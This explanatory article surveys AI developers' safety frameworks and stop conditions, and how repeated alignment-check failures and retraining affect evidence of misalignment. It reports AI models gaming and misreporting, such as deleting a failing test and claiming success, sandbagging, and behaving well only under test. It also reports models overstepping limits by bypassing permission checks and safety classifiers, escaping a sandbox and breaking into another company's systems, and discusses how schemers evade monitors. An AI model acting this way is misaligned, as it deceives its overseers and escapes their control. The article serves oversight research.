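# Stop conditions when frontier AI models repeatedly fail alignment checks

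## What an alignment check and a stop condition are

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on the severe risks those models might pose. A framework sets out which findings about a model would require the developer to add safeguards, hold back a release or stop training. A stop condition is a rule that requires the developer to halt or wait if it makes a particular finding. Most of the findings in these policies concern capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone with basic training make a biological weapon. But a model that is no more capable than its developer expected may still deceive its users or get around the limits they set, and it may keep doing so after the developer has tried to correct it.

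### Misalignment, capability and propensity

Developers train a model on large amounts of data, then adjust it with examples and feedback, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They cannot fully predict how it will behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions.

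Suppose an engineer asks a model to fix a program that fails one of its tests. The model cannot find the fault, so it deletes the test and reports that the program now passes all its tests. The engineer did not get the working program or the honest account of the work that they wanted.

Ordinary training can push a model that way. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, AI systems trained with feedback on their answers became better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right without becoming more accurate, because the feedback rewarded a stand-in for the real goal. A model can also learn the wrong lesson when the goal itself is sound. Another team trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when the researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. Neither failure did any harm. But early evidence suggests that more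 capable systems are more likely to find and exploit behaviour that the feedback rewards by mistake, and Bengio and colleagues think it is unclear whether the misbehaviour recorded so far is a sign of worse to come.

How much a misaligned model matters depends partly on its abilities, so researchers separate a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do). *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper that measures power-seeking in leading models, treats both as necessary for loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably correct an AI system or shut it down. The capabilities it lists include deception and AI research. The propensities include power-seeking and reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way the task's designers did not intend.

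Deception appears on both sides of that list, as a capability and as a propensity, and the two are easy to confuse. A model that can write a convincing lie when a tester asks for one has the capability, while a model that lies to its user about deleting a test, without being asked to, has shown the propensity. A capability test tries to draw out the model's best performance, but a propensity test has to detect what the model does when left to choose, so it matters a great deal whether the test situation resembles the real one.

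A developer can in principle keep control of a misaligned model. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes alignment with the developer as sufficient for control but not necessary, since strong enough safety measures might control an unaligned system. It also notes that researchers dispute whether any measures would be strong enough for a highly capable one. The paper covers only capabilities, partly because research on propensities is still sparse. That probably helps explain why developers found it easier to write rules about what models can do than about what they are inclined to do.

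### Kinds of alignment check

An alignment check is any test, audit or monitoring result that someone uses to judge whether a model pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its developer did not intend. The most common kind is the behavioural test, in which testers put the model in a constructed situation, give it a task and perhaps an opportunity to cheat, and record what it does over many runs. The result is a rate, which is convenient to use in a rule. But Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, which is known as evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the rate will look reassuring but be little evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

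A developer can also bring in outsiders to run their own tests or review the developer's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of its framework, committed the company to having qualified third parties audit its evaluations, either by reproducing the findings or by reviewing the method. An audit makes the developer less tempted to interpret a doubtful result favorably. It does not remove evaluation awareness, because an outside tester's scenario is still a test. Auditors also see only what the developer gives them access to.

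Interpretability researchers examine the computations inside a model, rather than its behaviour, for patterns that accompany deception or another concealed aim. If this method worked dependably, it would address the concern that models may behave well only when they are being tested. It is not yet dependable. Bengio and colleagues consider monitors of this type an efficient way to detect deception, but neither robust nor reliable.

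Monitoring covers what a model does in actual use. Staff or other AI systems read logs of its actions and often its chain of thought, the text that many models produce while working through a problem. This text can expose a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. Bengio and colleagues point out, however, that if developers train a model to produce harmless-looking chains of thought, it can learn to make them misleading. Monitoring also includes user reports. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which OpenAI counts it as one kind of evidence of alignment if user reports, monitoring and manual inspection of earlier deployments have shown no significant sign of unexpected failures.

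Developers combine these methods. In the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company plans regular assessments of its models' "behavioral patterns and propensities" that draw on interpretability, and it intends to have people attack its auditing methods to test them. It declines to guarantee the outcome because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. These checks are better at showing that a problem exists than at ruling one out. A lie in a test is an observed behavior of the model, even if its meaning is open to argument, but the absence of a lie could mean either that the model has no tendency to lie or that the test missed it.

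### Training, internal use and release

A stop condition can apply at different stages of a model's development and use. During training, the developer is still changing the model. In internal deployment, the company's own staff use it, often to write code or run experiments, before or without a public release. Public release makes it available to customers. A company can halt one of these and continue the others, so saying that a model was "paused" is ambiguous unless the company specifies the stage.

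Developers have drawn the line between development and deployment differently. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) (2023) separated the risks of merely possessing a powerful model, which bear on whether to keep training it, from the risks of using it, including use by Anthropic's own staff. OpenAI's framework of the same year defined deployment as release "for external impact" and development as work that enhances the technology. An engineer's use of an unreleased model for everyday coding fits neither definition well. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) kept the two stages. It requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, and during development as well for one with "Critical" capability.

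Public release is the obvious danger point for misuse by outsiders, but it may not be for misalignment. Bengio and colleagues say the severity of a loss of control depends on the systems a model interacts with, the channels it can act through and the permissions it holds, and a model used inside an AI company may have many of each. Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage, for now, to come mostly from models used heavily within major AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence about their own safety. A rule that only delays release would still let a company use such a model internally.

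### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic credits the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, with first suggesting responsible scaling policies. The group's testing arm, ARC Evals, later became the independent organisation METR. AISafety.info's *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)* quotes METR's definition, which says that such a policy specifies the level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections. The policy also sets out, as a stop condition in outline, when it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up until those protections improve.

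Anthropic's RSP, the first from a major AI company, took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic modeled its structure on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Each AI safety level is defined by a set of capabilities and has matching precautions. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could build models whose required precautions it could not yet meet.

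OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with the beta version of its Preparedness Framework. Staff would score each model from low to critical, with and without safeguards, in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI would deploy only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and develop further only those that scored high or below. The document is almost entirely about capability, but it has one sentence about alignment. OpenAI wrote that to guard against critical risk, it would need "dependable evidence that the model is sufficiently aligned" not to begin critical-risk tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. The document does not specify what evidence would count as dependable, or what would happen if OpenAI never obtained it.

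Governments then turned the practice into a common pledge. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a framework, to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and to explain how it would stay within them. In the extreme case, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risks below those thresholds.

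That is the strongest stopping language the industry has jointly accepted, but the commitments are voluntary. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges whether the remaining risk falls below them. Thresholds can be based on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which a model operates. A signatory could therefore set a threshold for misalignment, but the commitments do not require one.

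More organisations joined afterwards, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that every policy it studied had capability thresholds, evaluations to see whether a model is nearing them, and security and deployment measures for when it does. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the frameworks have since informed legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

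### The four parts of a stop condition

A complete stop condition has a trigger, a required action, a condition for resuming and a list of exceptions. An invented rule shows how they fit together:

> If a model gives a false account of its own work in more than 5 of 500 test tasks, the company stops using it internally and does not release it. The company may resume once a corrected version passes the test and an outside tester confirms the result. The board may waive the rule if the company needs the model to stop a cyberattack in progress.

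The trigger is the finding of more than five false accounts in 500 tasks. Because the threshold is a number, two people looking at the same results would agree on whether the company had reached it, provided they agreed on what makes an account false. The required action covers internal use and release but not training, because engineers need to train the model to correct it. The condition for resuming determines how long the stop lasts. Without one, a company could declare a pause and end it the following week with nothing changed. The waiver allows exceptions, and its scope matters as much as the number in the trigger, because a board that could set the rule aside for any important commercial reason would not be bound by the other three parts.

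The 2023 RSP had all four. Anthropic would test for dangerous capabilities every three months and after each fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It intended the tests to trigger somewhat below the capability levels it feared. If a model triggered a test before the matching security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the model proved close to the next safety level, Anthropic would not resume training until it had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic might loosen these restrictions, in consultation with governments, only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling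 so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

One branch of that procedure let Anthropic conclude that the test had been too cautious. It would then build new evaluations, update the policy and continue training. A sensible procedure needs a branch like this because tests can be wrong, but it also means that Anthropic could respond to a failed test by replacing the test.

The RSP's trigger was a capability, so a pause could end without the model losing that capability. If a model could help build a weapon, the company could resume training once it had built stronger protections around the model. Under the invented rule, the trigger is the model's conduct, so the company has to correct the model and test it again. The same test then starts and ends the pause, and the engineers correcting the model know what it measures.

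Suppose the model gives 12 false accounts on the first test and, after the engineers retrain it, nine on the second. Under the invented rule, the stop stays in force and the engineers may try again as often as they like. Repeated failures have no consequences beyond those of the first. The rule does not specify what the company must do when a retrained model fails again. The company might keep retraining until some version scores five, go back to an earlier model, hold this one under tight restrictions, or give it up.

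## Which alignment findings set off a duty to act

The invented rule stops a company from using a model because of the model's own conduct. Frontier developers have rarely written such rules. In most of their frameworks, a duty begins when a model has enough ability or access to do severe harm. Developers then use alignment checks as part of their argument that the harm will not happen. xAI came closest to the invented rule in 2025, when it set a maximum rate of lying for the models it deploys. Under other developers' frameworks, a model can fail an alignment check quite badly without creating any new duty except to report the result.

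### Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP, which took effect on 8 July 2026, includes a threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. A system meets it if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for autonomous work and subterfuge. Together these must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic qualifies "could" with "if directed toward this goal", so the threshold applies whether or not the model has such a goal. An honest model that runs much of a company's research would therefore cross it, while a model that lies in half its tests but only answers questions about train times would not.

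For systems over the threshold, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a "strong argument" that they will not carry out such sabotage. While the risk is merely plausible, the argument can be simple and rest mostly on what the model is unable to do. As the risk becomes harder to exclude, Anthropic expects some combination of four things:

- restrictions and code review that limit the model's opportunities for sabotage
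- tests showing that it lacks the ability to sabotage anything irreversibly, which would usually mean unnoticed
- monitoring or restriction of its use inside the company
- evidence that it lacks the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users

Evidence about propensity is one item on the list, and the phrase "some combination" allows a developer to omit it. A developer whose model failed its honesty tests could still base its case on tight monitoring and the model's limited ability. That case might be sound, but because the developer can make it, a failed test alone doesn't establish a duty to act.

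The "strong argument" standard is also part of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic itself plans to describe its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk in a Risk Report every three to six months. It expects to meet the standard continually but doesn't guarantee that it will, and it doesn't define how strong an argument must be. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to judge the arguments. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, until third parties do so, a design based on flexibility and a "strong argument" makes trust in the company its central principle.

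A misalignment finding can trigger one firm duty under the RSP, which is to publish an analysis. Anthropic must do so within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use could pose misalignment risks significantly greater than those of any model it has publicly analysed. The RSP gives the model's propensities as an example of what the analysis would cover. A bad alignment result could trigger this duty, but so could a jump in capability.

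Anthropic's most demanding standard for alignment evidence applies past a threshold for automated research. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly accounts for a doubling in the rate of progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by nine, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. At that point, Anthropic recommends that a developer argue either that nobody has trained its models, deliberately or by accident, to have dangerous goals, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. The developer should also consider that AI systems may have done much of the research behind the risk assessment, and may have tampered with it.

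*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the misalignment risk from the company's deployed models as practice for obligations that might later come into force under its earlier policy. It found the risk very low but "not fully negligible". Those obligations also depended on a capability threshold, so no alignment result, however bad, would have brought them forward.

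Developers can also clear a model mainly on the basis of its capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall under the RSP that the new model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable existing model. That conclusion covers misalignment as well as weapons and automated research. This shortcut is sensible if a less capable model can do less damage, but it provides little evidence about propensity, because a weaker model may be more inclined to deceive than a stronger one.

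### How Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report treats known misalignment

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is a full-length example of this type of argument. It covers models in use on 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" that Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall. The report addresses the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation might exploit or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later.

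Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. A model might hold back its effort across safety research, or sabotage particular pieces of it. It might plant backdoors in code, or poison the training data of its successors. It might copy its own weights to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed on Anthropic's. It might also undermine research at rival AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

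The report separates misalignment that Anthropic has already seen from misalignment it may have missed. The second category divides again into severe misalignment that would show across a wide range of inputs and severe misalignment that only particular inputs would bring out. For each kind, Anthropic's estimate has the form of a product:

> risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do if nothing stopped it × chance that safeguards fail

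Anthropic's ratings come out roughly as follows.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Harm if nothing stopped it | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already observed | Yes | Low | Low |
| Unseen, across many inputs | Very unlikely | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unseen, on particular inputs | Unlikely, with less confidence | Low | Low |

For misalignment that Anthropic has already observed, the first factor is at its maximum, but the product stays small because Anthropic rates the other two factors low. It finds the examples concerning but not catastrophic, thinks the models were trying to do well at their assigned tasks, and reports no evidence of covert misalignment.

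The system card for Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos 5, describes examples of such conduct. Anthropic's monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it launched other agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that they were "aimed at completing the user's task". An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. Anthropic rated that incident low severity.

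Motive matters here. A model that evades a permission check to finish a job will probably stop when the job is done, whereas one with a long-term aim of its own may not. Still, it seems reasonable not to rely too much on this distinction, because the check exists to keep the model within its limits whatever its motive.

An overeager model with no hidden aims can also cause harm. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the August report, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026).

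Anthropic rated the harm from known misbehaviour as low, with two caveats. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is inherently hard to detect. And when the report came out, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of one known case, a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 at the UK's AI Security Institute.

Anthropic relies much more on alignment checks to detect severe misalignment that would show across many inputs. Its earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no such misalignment. When its researchers deliberately trained a model to be misaligned throughout, the misalignment was easy to spot. Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is highly unlikely to appear in deployment without having appeared in training, and it believes its alignment assessment remains reliable even when a model can tell it is being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into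 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then became less confident in the lesson from the deliberately misaligned models.

A clean assessment lowers Anthropic's estimate of the chance that a model has unseen misalignment. When a model fails an assessment, Anthropic has observed more misalignment and needs to estimate how much harm it would do.

Misalignment that only particular inputs trigger is harder to rule out, because testers may never try those inputs. Anthropic makes similar arguments about this kind of misalignment, but with less confidence. Here, where the alignment evidence is weakest, it also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe by any of the eight pathways, and that current models are not capable enough to do so.

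The argument about safeguards needs four steps to hold. A model attempting something harmful would probably try more than once, many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, and Anthropic would detect at least one and then stop the harm. If each step had a 90% chance of holding (an invented figure), all four would hold about 66% of the time. The argument suits harms that Anthropic can reverse, but a model that copies its weights to an outside computer needs to succeed only once. Anthropic therefore argues separately that it would probably contain an escaped model before the model did damage.

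Several of the low ratings depend on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately defeat the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. If models lack these capabilities, the fact that Anthropic has seen no scheming is decent evidence that little is taking place. Otherwise, those ratings fail together. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model is severely misaligned and a 1 in 100 chance that safeguards miss it. If the two are independent, the combined chance is 1 in 10,000. But if the misaligned models are also the ones able to hide it, the combined chance could be close to 1 in 100.

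Anthropic also considers the risks from unlisted pathways and from deliberately engineered misalignment to be low. It bases the first rating mainly on its staff having thought hard about what could go wrong. For the second, it argues that a capable backdoor would be hard to plant undetected and that few people would have a motive.

Anthropic had followed the same pattern in April 2026 with Mythos Preview. It identified alignment failures in that model, called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and said it needed to speed up its work on mitigations. The RSP specifies no action for the later increase from "very low" to "low". Axios reported that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly.

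### OpenAI's capability levels and research categories

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, ties safeguards to capability more openly. OpenAI tracks three areas, and a model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs security controls. If the High capability is biological or chemical, or in cybersecurity, the model also needs safeguards against misuse before external release. High cybersecurity capability further requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment.

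OpenAI singles out cybersecurity because a model that can hack may be able to get past the sandboxes and monitoring that constrain it. If it could also act for long periods without direction, it could undermine OpenAI's tracking of every other risk. OpenAI defines High capability in AI self-improvement as equivalent to giving each of its researchers a highly performant mid-career engineer as an assistant. It requires only security controls at that level, though the same worry might seem to apply to a model that does AI research inside the company. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the newsletter AI Lab Watch, objected to that gap but still thought the new text clearly better than the old one, which had given alignment a single sentence.

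OpenAI's misalignment safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk that a misaligned model evades human control and causes severe harm. OpenAI offers several claims that could support a finding that they do. One is that the model lacks the capability to act autonomously. The others concern its values, its obedience to instructions, and the oversight and technical limits around it. One of these claims can be enough for each route to severe harm, so OpenAI could meet the standard without showing that the model is aligned.

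Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that when OpenAI did argue from alignment, it seemed to regard behavioural tests, or even the record of earlier models, as potentially sufficient evidence. A scheming model could defeat such tests by taking catastrophic actions so rarely that none turned up before deployment. He also noted that OpenAI did not specify the level of assurance it would require, which makes it hard to establish that the company has fallen short.

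OpenAI placed several topics closer to alignment in a separate list of research categories. These are areas that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet its five criteria for tracking, which include a plausible route to harm and a way to measure the capability. For each, the framework gives a "potential response":

- *Sandbagging* covers a model's ability and propensity to perform differently in evaluations than in real conditions. OpenAI would look for a testing method that overcomes it, or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.
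- *Undermining safeguards* covers deception, collusion with the models that oversee it, and sabotage of safety code. OpenAI would require its case for the safeguards to withstand whatever it had discovered, if the model also had High or Critical capability in a tracked area.
- *Long-range autonomy* is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI would require a report on misalignment safeguards, again only for a model with High or Critical capability.

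The other two categories are autonomous replication, and nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI's framework does cover alignment findings, because its definitions of sandbagging and undermining safeguards both include propensity. But the potential response for undermining safeguards applies only once a model reaches a certain capability level. If testers found that a model below the High level in every tracked area regularly sabotaged its own monitoring, that response would not apply.

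It is also unclear how long-range autonomy interacts with the cybersecurity rule. The table of tracked categories requires misalignment safeguards for High cyber capability unconditionally, but its explanation of the risk refers to cyber capability combined with long-range autonomy. Stein-Perlman noticed the ambiguity in 2025, and it became a public dispute when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

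### Google DeepMind, xAI and the other developers

Google DeepMind directly addressed deceptive models in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework defined two levels of instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out which intermediate steps would serve a goal. At the first level, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind could not rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. The framework suggested responding with automated monitoring of the model's explicit reasoning. At the second level, that monitoring would no longer be enough to rule out this danger, and the framework left the response to further research.

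Both levels measure how successfully a model could scheme, so an entirely loyal model could reach both, and one that schemed in every test would reach neither if it did so clumsily. In September 2025 the company extended its treatment of misalignment to models that could accelerate AI research to potentially destabilising levels. It would review a safety case for those models before large-scale internal deployment as well as before external launch. This brought the requirements for internal use closer to those for release, but the trigger was still capability.

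xAI took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. As a condition of deployment, it required a dishonesty rate of less than one in two on MASK, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. MASK separates lying from being wrong. Testers first ask the model a question in neutral terms to find out what it believes. They then put it under pressure to say something else, for instance by asking it to write publicity for a company whose record it knows to be bad. If its statement contradicts the belief it gave earlier, that counts as a lie. A model that is simply mistaken, and consistent about it, has not lied.

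This is a real propensity trigger with a numerical threshold, and anyone with access to the model and the test could check the result. The threshold is very lenient, since a model that lied in 249 of 500 cases would pass, whereas the invented rule stops a model at six. MASK also measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, not whether it deceives people in pursuit of its own ends. A model could score well and still conceal a plan, or score badly because it is too willing to play a role a user assigns.

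The first frameworks from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, all published by February 2025, had no comparable provision. Meta's covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats. Microsoft's and Amazon's covered similar threats and added the ability to automate AI research and development. All three based their thresholds on what a model could do or help someone do, so a finding that it habitually deceived its users would not have crossed one.

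### Proving danger and ruling it out

The wording of a trigger also decides what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose one company must stop if it finds that a model is dangerous, and another must stop unless it finds that the model is safe. If both run the same tests and can't tell whether the model is safe, the first can carry on but the second must stop, because only the second needed to show that the model was safe.

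Ruling out a rare behaviour takes a lot of testing. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 500 tasks has about a 5% chance of catching it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take about 30,000 tasks. Even 30,000 won't reveal the behaviour if the model recognises all of them as tests and behaves well because of it (evaluation awareness).

Under the RSP in force when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" once a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, meaning it could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic would have had to identify the most immediate misalignment risks and explain how it had mitigated them. In February 2026, it determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we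 would like".

Anthropic did not treat that doubt as equivalent to crossing the threshold. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6. This was a reasonable way to handle an unreliable measurement, because the duty to report no longer depended on a close judgement about the threshold. But the arrangement did not require Anthropic to hold the model back while the doubt remained.

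In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model but thought the process behind it was "breaking down". One of his examples was a test of whether the model could time harmful actions strategically. Anthropic was less confident in the result because it had not drawn out the model's full ability, and it had no substitute test. Mowshowitz would have assumed that future models had the ability. He also pointed out that a model trying to appear safe has an incentive to do badly on such a test.

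The current RSP uses both kinds of wording. For misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, sabotage need only be "plausible", which puts the burden on the developer early. For automated research, the threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is, although one part of the definition refers to plausibility. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how much this difference can matter. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further and read the evidence as showing that "dramatic acceleration" had already arrived.

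On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had determined it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a day earlier, Anthropic had said it did not consider its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". If Anthropic had been required to show that a model had not met the threshold, that uncertainty would have been enough to count Mythos 5.2 as having met it.

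## What repeated failure and retraining show about a model

Under the invented rule, a model that gives 12 false accounts in its first test and nine in its second has failed twice and may not have improved in between. If its true rate of false accounts were 2%, or 10 in 500, both results could easily occur by chance. The same model would also pass about 6.5% of the time by giving five or fewer. An engineer who changed nothing and reran the test ten times would have roughly even odds of at least one pass.

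Engineers normally change something between tests, so a pass after repeated failures may mean that they have corrected the model. The model may also have passed by chance or learned what the test measures. How likely each explanation is depends on the earlier failures and how the engineers used them.

### The retrain-and-retest loop

Developers test snapshots, which are versions of a model saved during training. When a snapshot fails, engineers read the transcripts and look for a cause. They may add or remove training examples, change which behaviour earns a reward, or go back to an earlier snapshot. Then they train again and repeat the tests.

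After a failure, developers can change the tests as well as the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in new ways that existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from these failures, worked on the model's alignment over long tasks and added monitoring of its whole sequence of actions. It then restored limited access. The new tests were necessary, but because the same failures shaped both the tests and the fix, a pass is better evidence about those failures than about ones nobody has seen.

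None of the rules described so far depends on how many attempts a model took to pass. xAI's limit on lying applied to the version it deployed, however badly earlier versions had scored. The main text of Anthropic's current RSP sets no maximum number of retraining rounds and has no special rule for repeated failures. Its Risk Reports must include alignment results for each model they cover, but the list of required contents doesn't mention earlier versions of that model. Anthropic could include those versions' results as other relevant evidence. If it doesn't, readers see the final pass without the earlier failures, which can change how strongly the pass suggests that the model is aligned.

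### How much a pass is worth after three failures

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer does not know whether its training recipe (its combination of data, rewards and methods) is good or bad, and the two are equally likely. A good recipe produces a misaligned model 5% of the time, and a bad one does so 80% of the time. The developer's alignment check catches 90% of misaligned models and wrongly fails 5% of aligned ones.

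If developers trained 10,000 models with each recipe and tested each model once, the results would look like this:

| Result | Good recipe | Bad recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned, passes | 50 | 800 |
| Aligned, passes | 9,025 | 1,900 |
| Fails | 925 | 7,300 |

Of the 11,775 models that pass, 850 are misaligned, so a model that passes on the first try has about a 7% chance of being misaligned.

Now suppose the developer's first three models fail and the fourth passes. A good recipe produces a failure 9.25% of the time, so three in a row have a probability of 0.0925³, or about 0.0008. For a bad recipe the figure is 0.73³, or about 0.389. The failures are roughly 490 times as likely under the bad recipe, so the developer almost certainly has that one. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of new evidence, combines these weights with the chances of a pass:

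> P(misaligned) = (0.0008 × 0.005 + 0.389 × 0.08) ÷ (0.0008 × 0.9075 + 0.389 × 0.27) ≈ 29%

The fourth model passed the same check as the model that passed first time, but it is about four times as likely to be misaligned. Most of the increase comes from the first failure. A model that passes after one failure has a 21% chance of being misaligned, and one that passes after two has a 28% chance. On these numbers, waiting for a third failure before requiring anything more would be rather late.

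The calculation so far assumes that the check works as well on the fourth model as on the first. If the last round of retraining also taught the model to pass the check, the check might now catch only 50% of misaligned models. In the bad recipe's column, 4,000 misaligned models would then pass along with the 1,900 aligned ones, and the chance that the passing model is misaligned would rise to about 68%.

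These results depend most on the assumption that all four models come from the same recipe. If each retraining were a new recipe with its own even odds of being good, the earlier failures would be irrelevant and the figure would return to 7%. It would also return to about 7% if the engineers had found a plausible cause and there was an even chance that their last change had turned a bad recipe into a good one. So it matters a great deal whether a developer can explain why the earlier models failed.

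How much repeated failures reveal also depends on how often the check fails aligned models. If it wrongly failed half of them, three failures would make the bad recipe only about four times as likely as the good one. A developer could then reasonably discount repeated failures, provided it had established that the check was poor before seeing the results. The example also treats alignment as a yes-or-no property, but a real model may behave well in most respects and badly in a few.

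### Selecting models with a check and training against it

How a developer uses a check determines whether retraining weakens it. Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) compares two ways to use one. In his example, 90% of the available training ideas produce a misaligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a model's weights is enough to turn a fail into a pass without making the model better aligned.

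A developer could save the alignment test until the end of training, discard any model that fails, and train another using a different idea. If 10 out of 100 models are aligned, and the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, then nine aligned and nine misaligned models would pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. A developer could instead build the test into training and penalise the model for failing it. MacDermott thinks this model's chance of being aligned would stay at about 10%, because training would mostly turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment. He accepts that this isn't a strict mathematical result, as nobody can be sure what path the training would take.

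He compares the two developers to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first to manage it probably speaks French. The other puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first person to come along has looked up the translation.

MacDermott concedes that selection won't help much if aligned models are very rare or the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance of alignment to just 2%. A commenter added that training ideas probably succeed or fail together, since many will work if alignment is easy and almost none will if it is hard. The three-failures example relies on this assumption. If it holds, discarding a model and retraining helps less than MacDermott's numbers suggest.

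Real retraining usually falls somewhere between these two uses. An engineer who notices a failed test and repairs a fault in the data has used the test to find the fault. An engineer who trains the model on corrected versions of the failed transcripts comes much closer to training against the test. Not everyone thinks developers should avoid this. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment, and that some are more useful in training while others are more useful held out for evaluation. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also argues that training against such measures can help to produce the behaviour developers want. This seems right, since a developer can hardly train a model to be honest without some measure of honesty, but a measure used in training becomes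 weaker evidence that the training worked.

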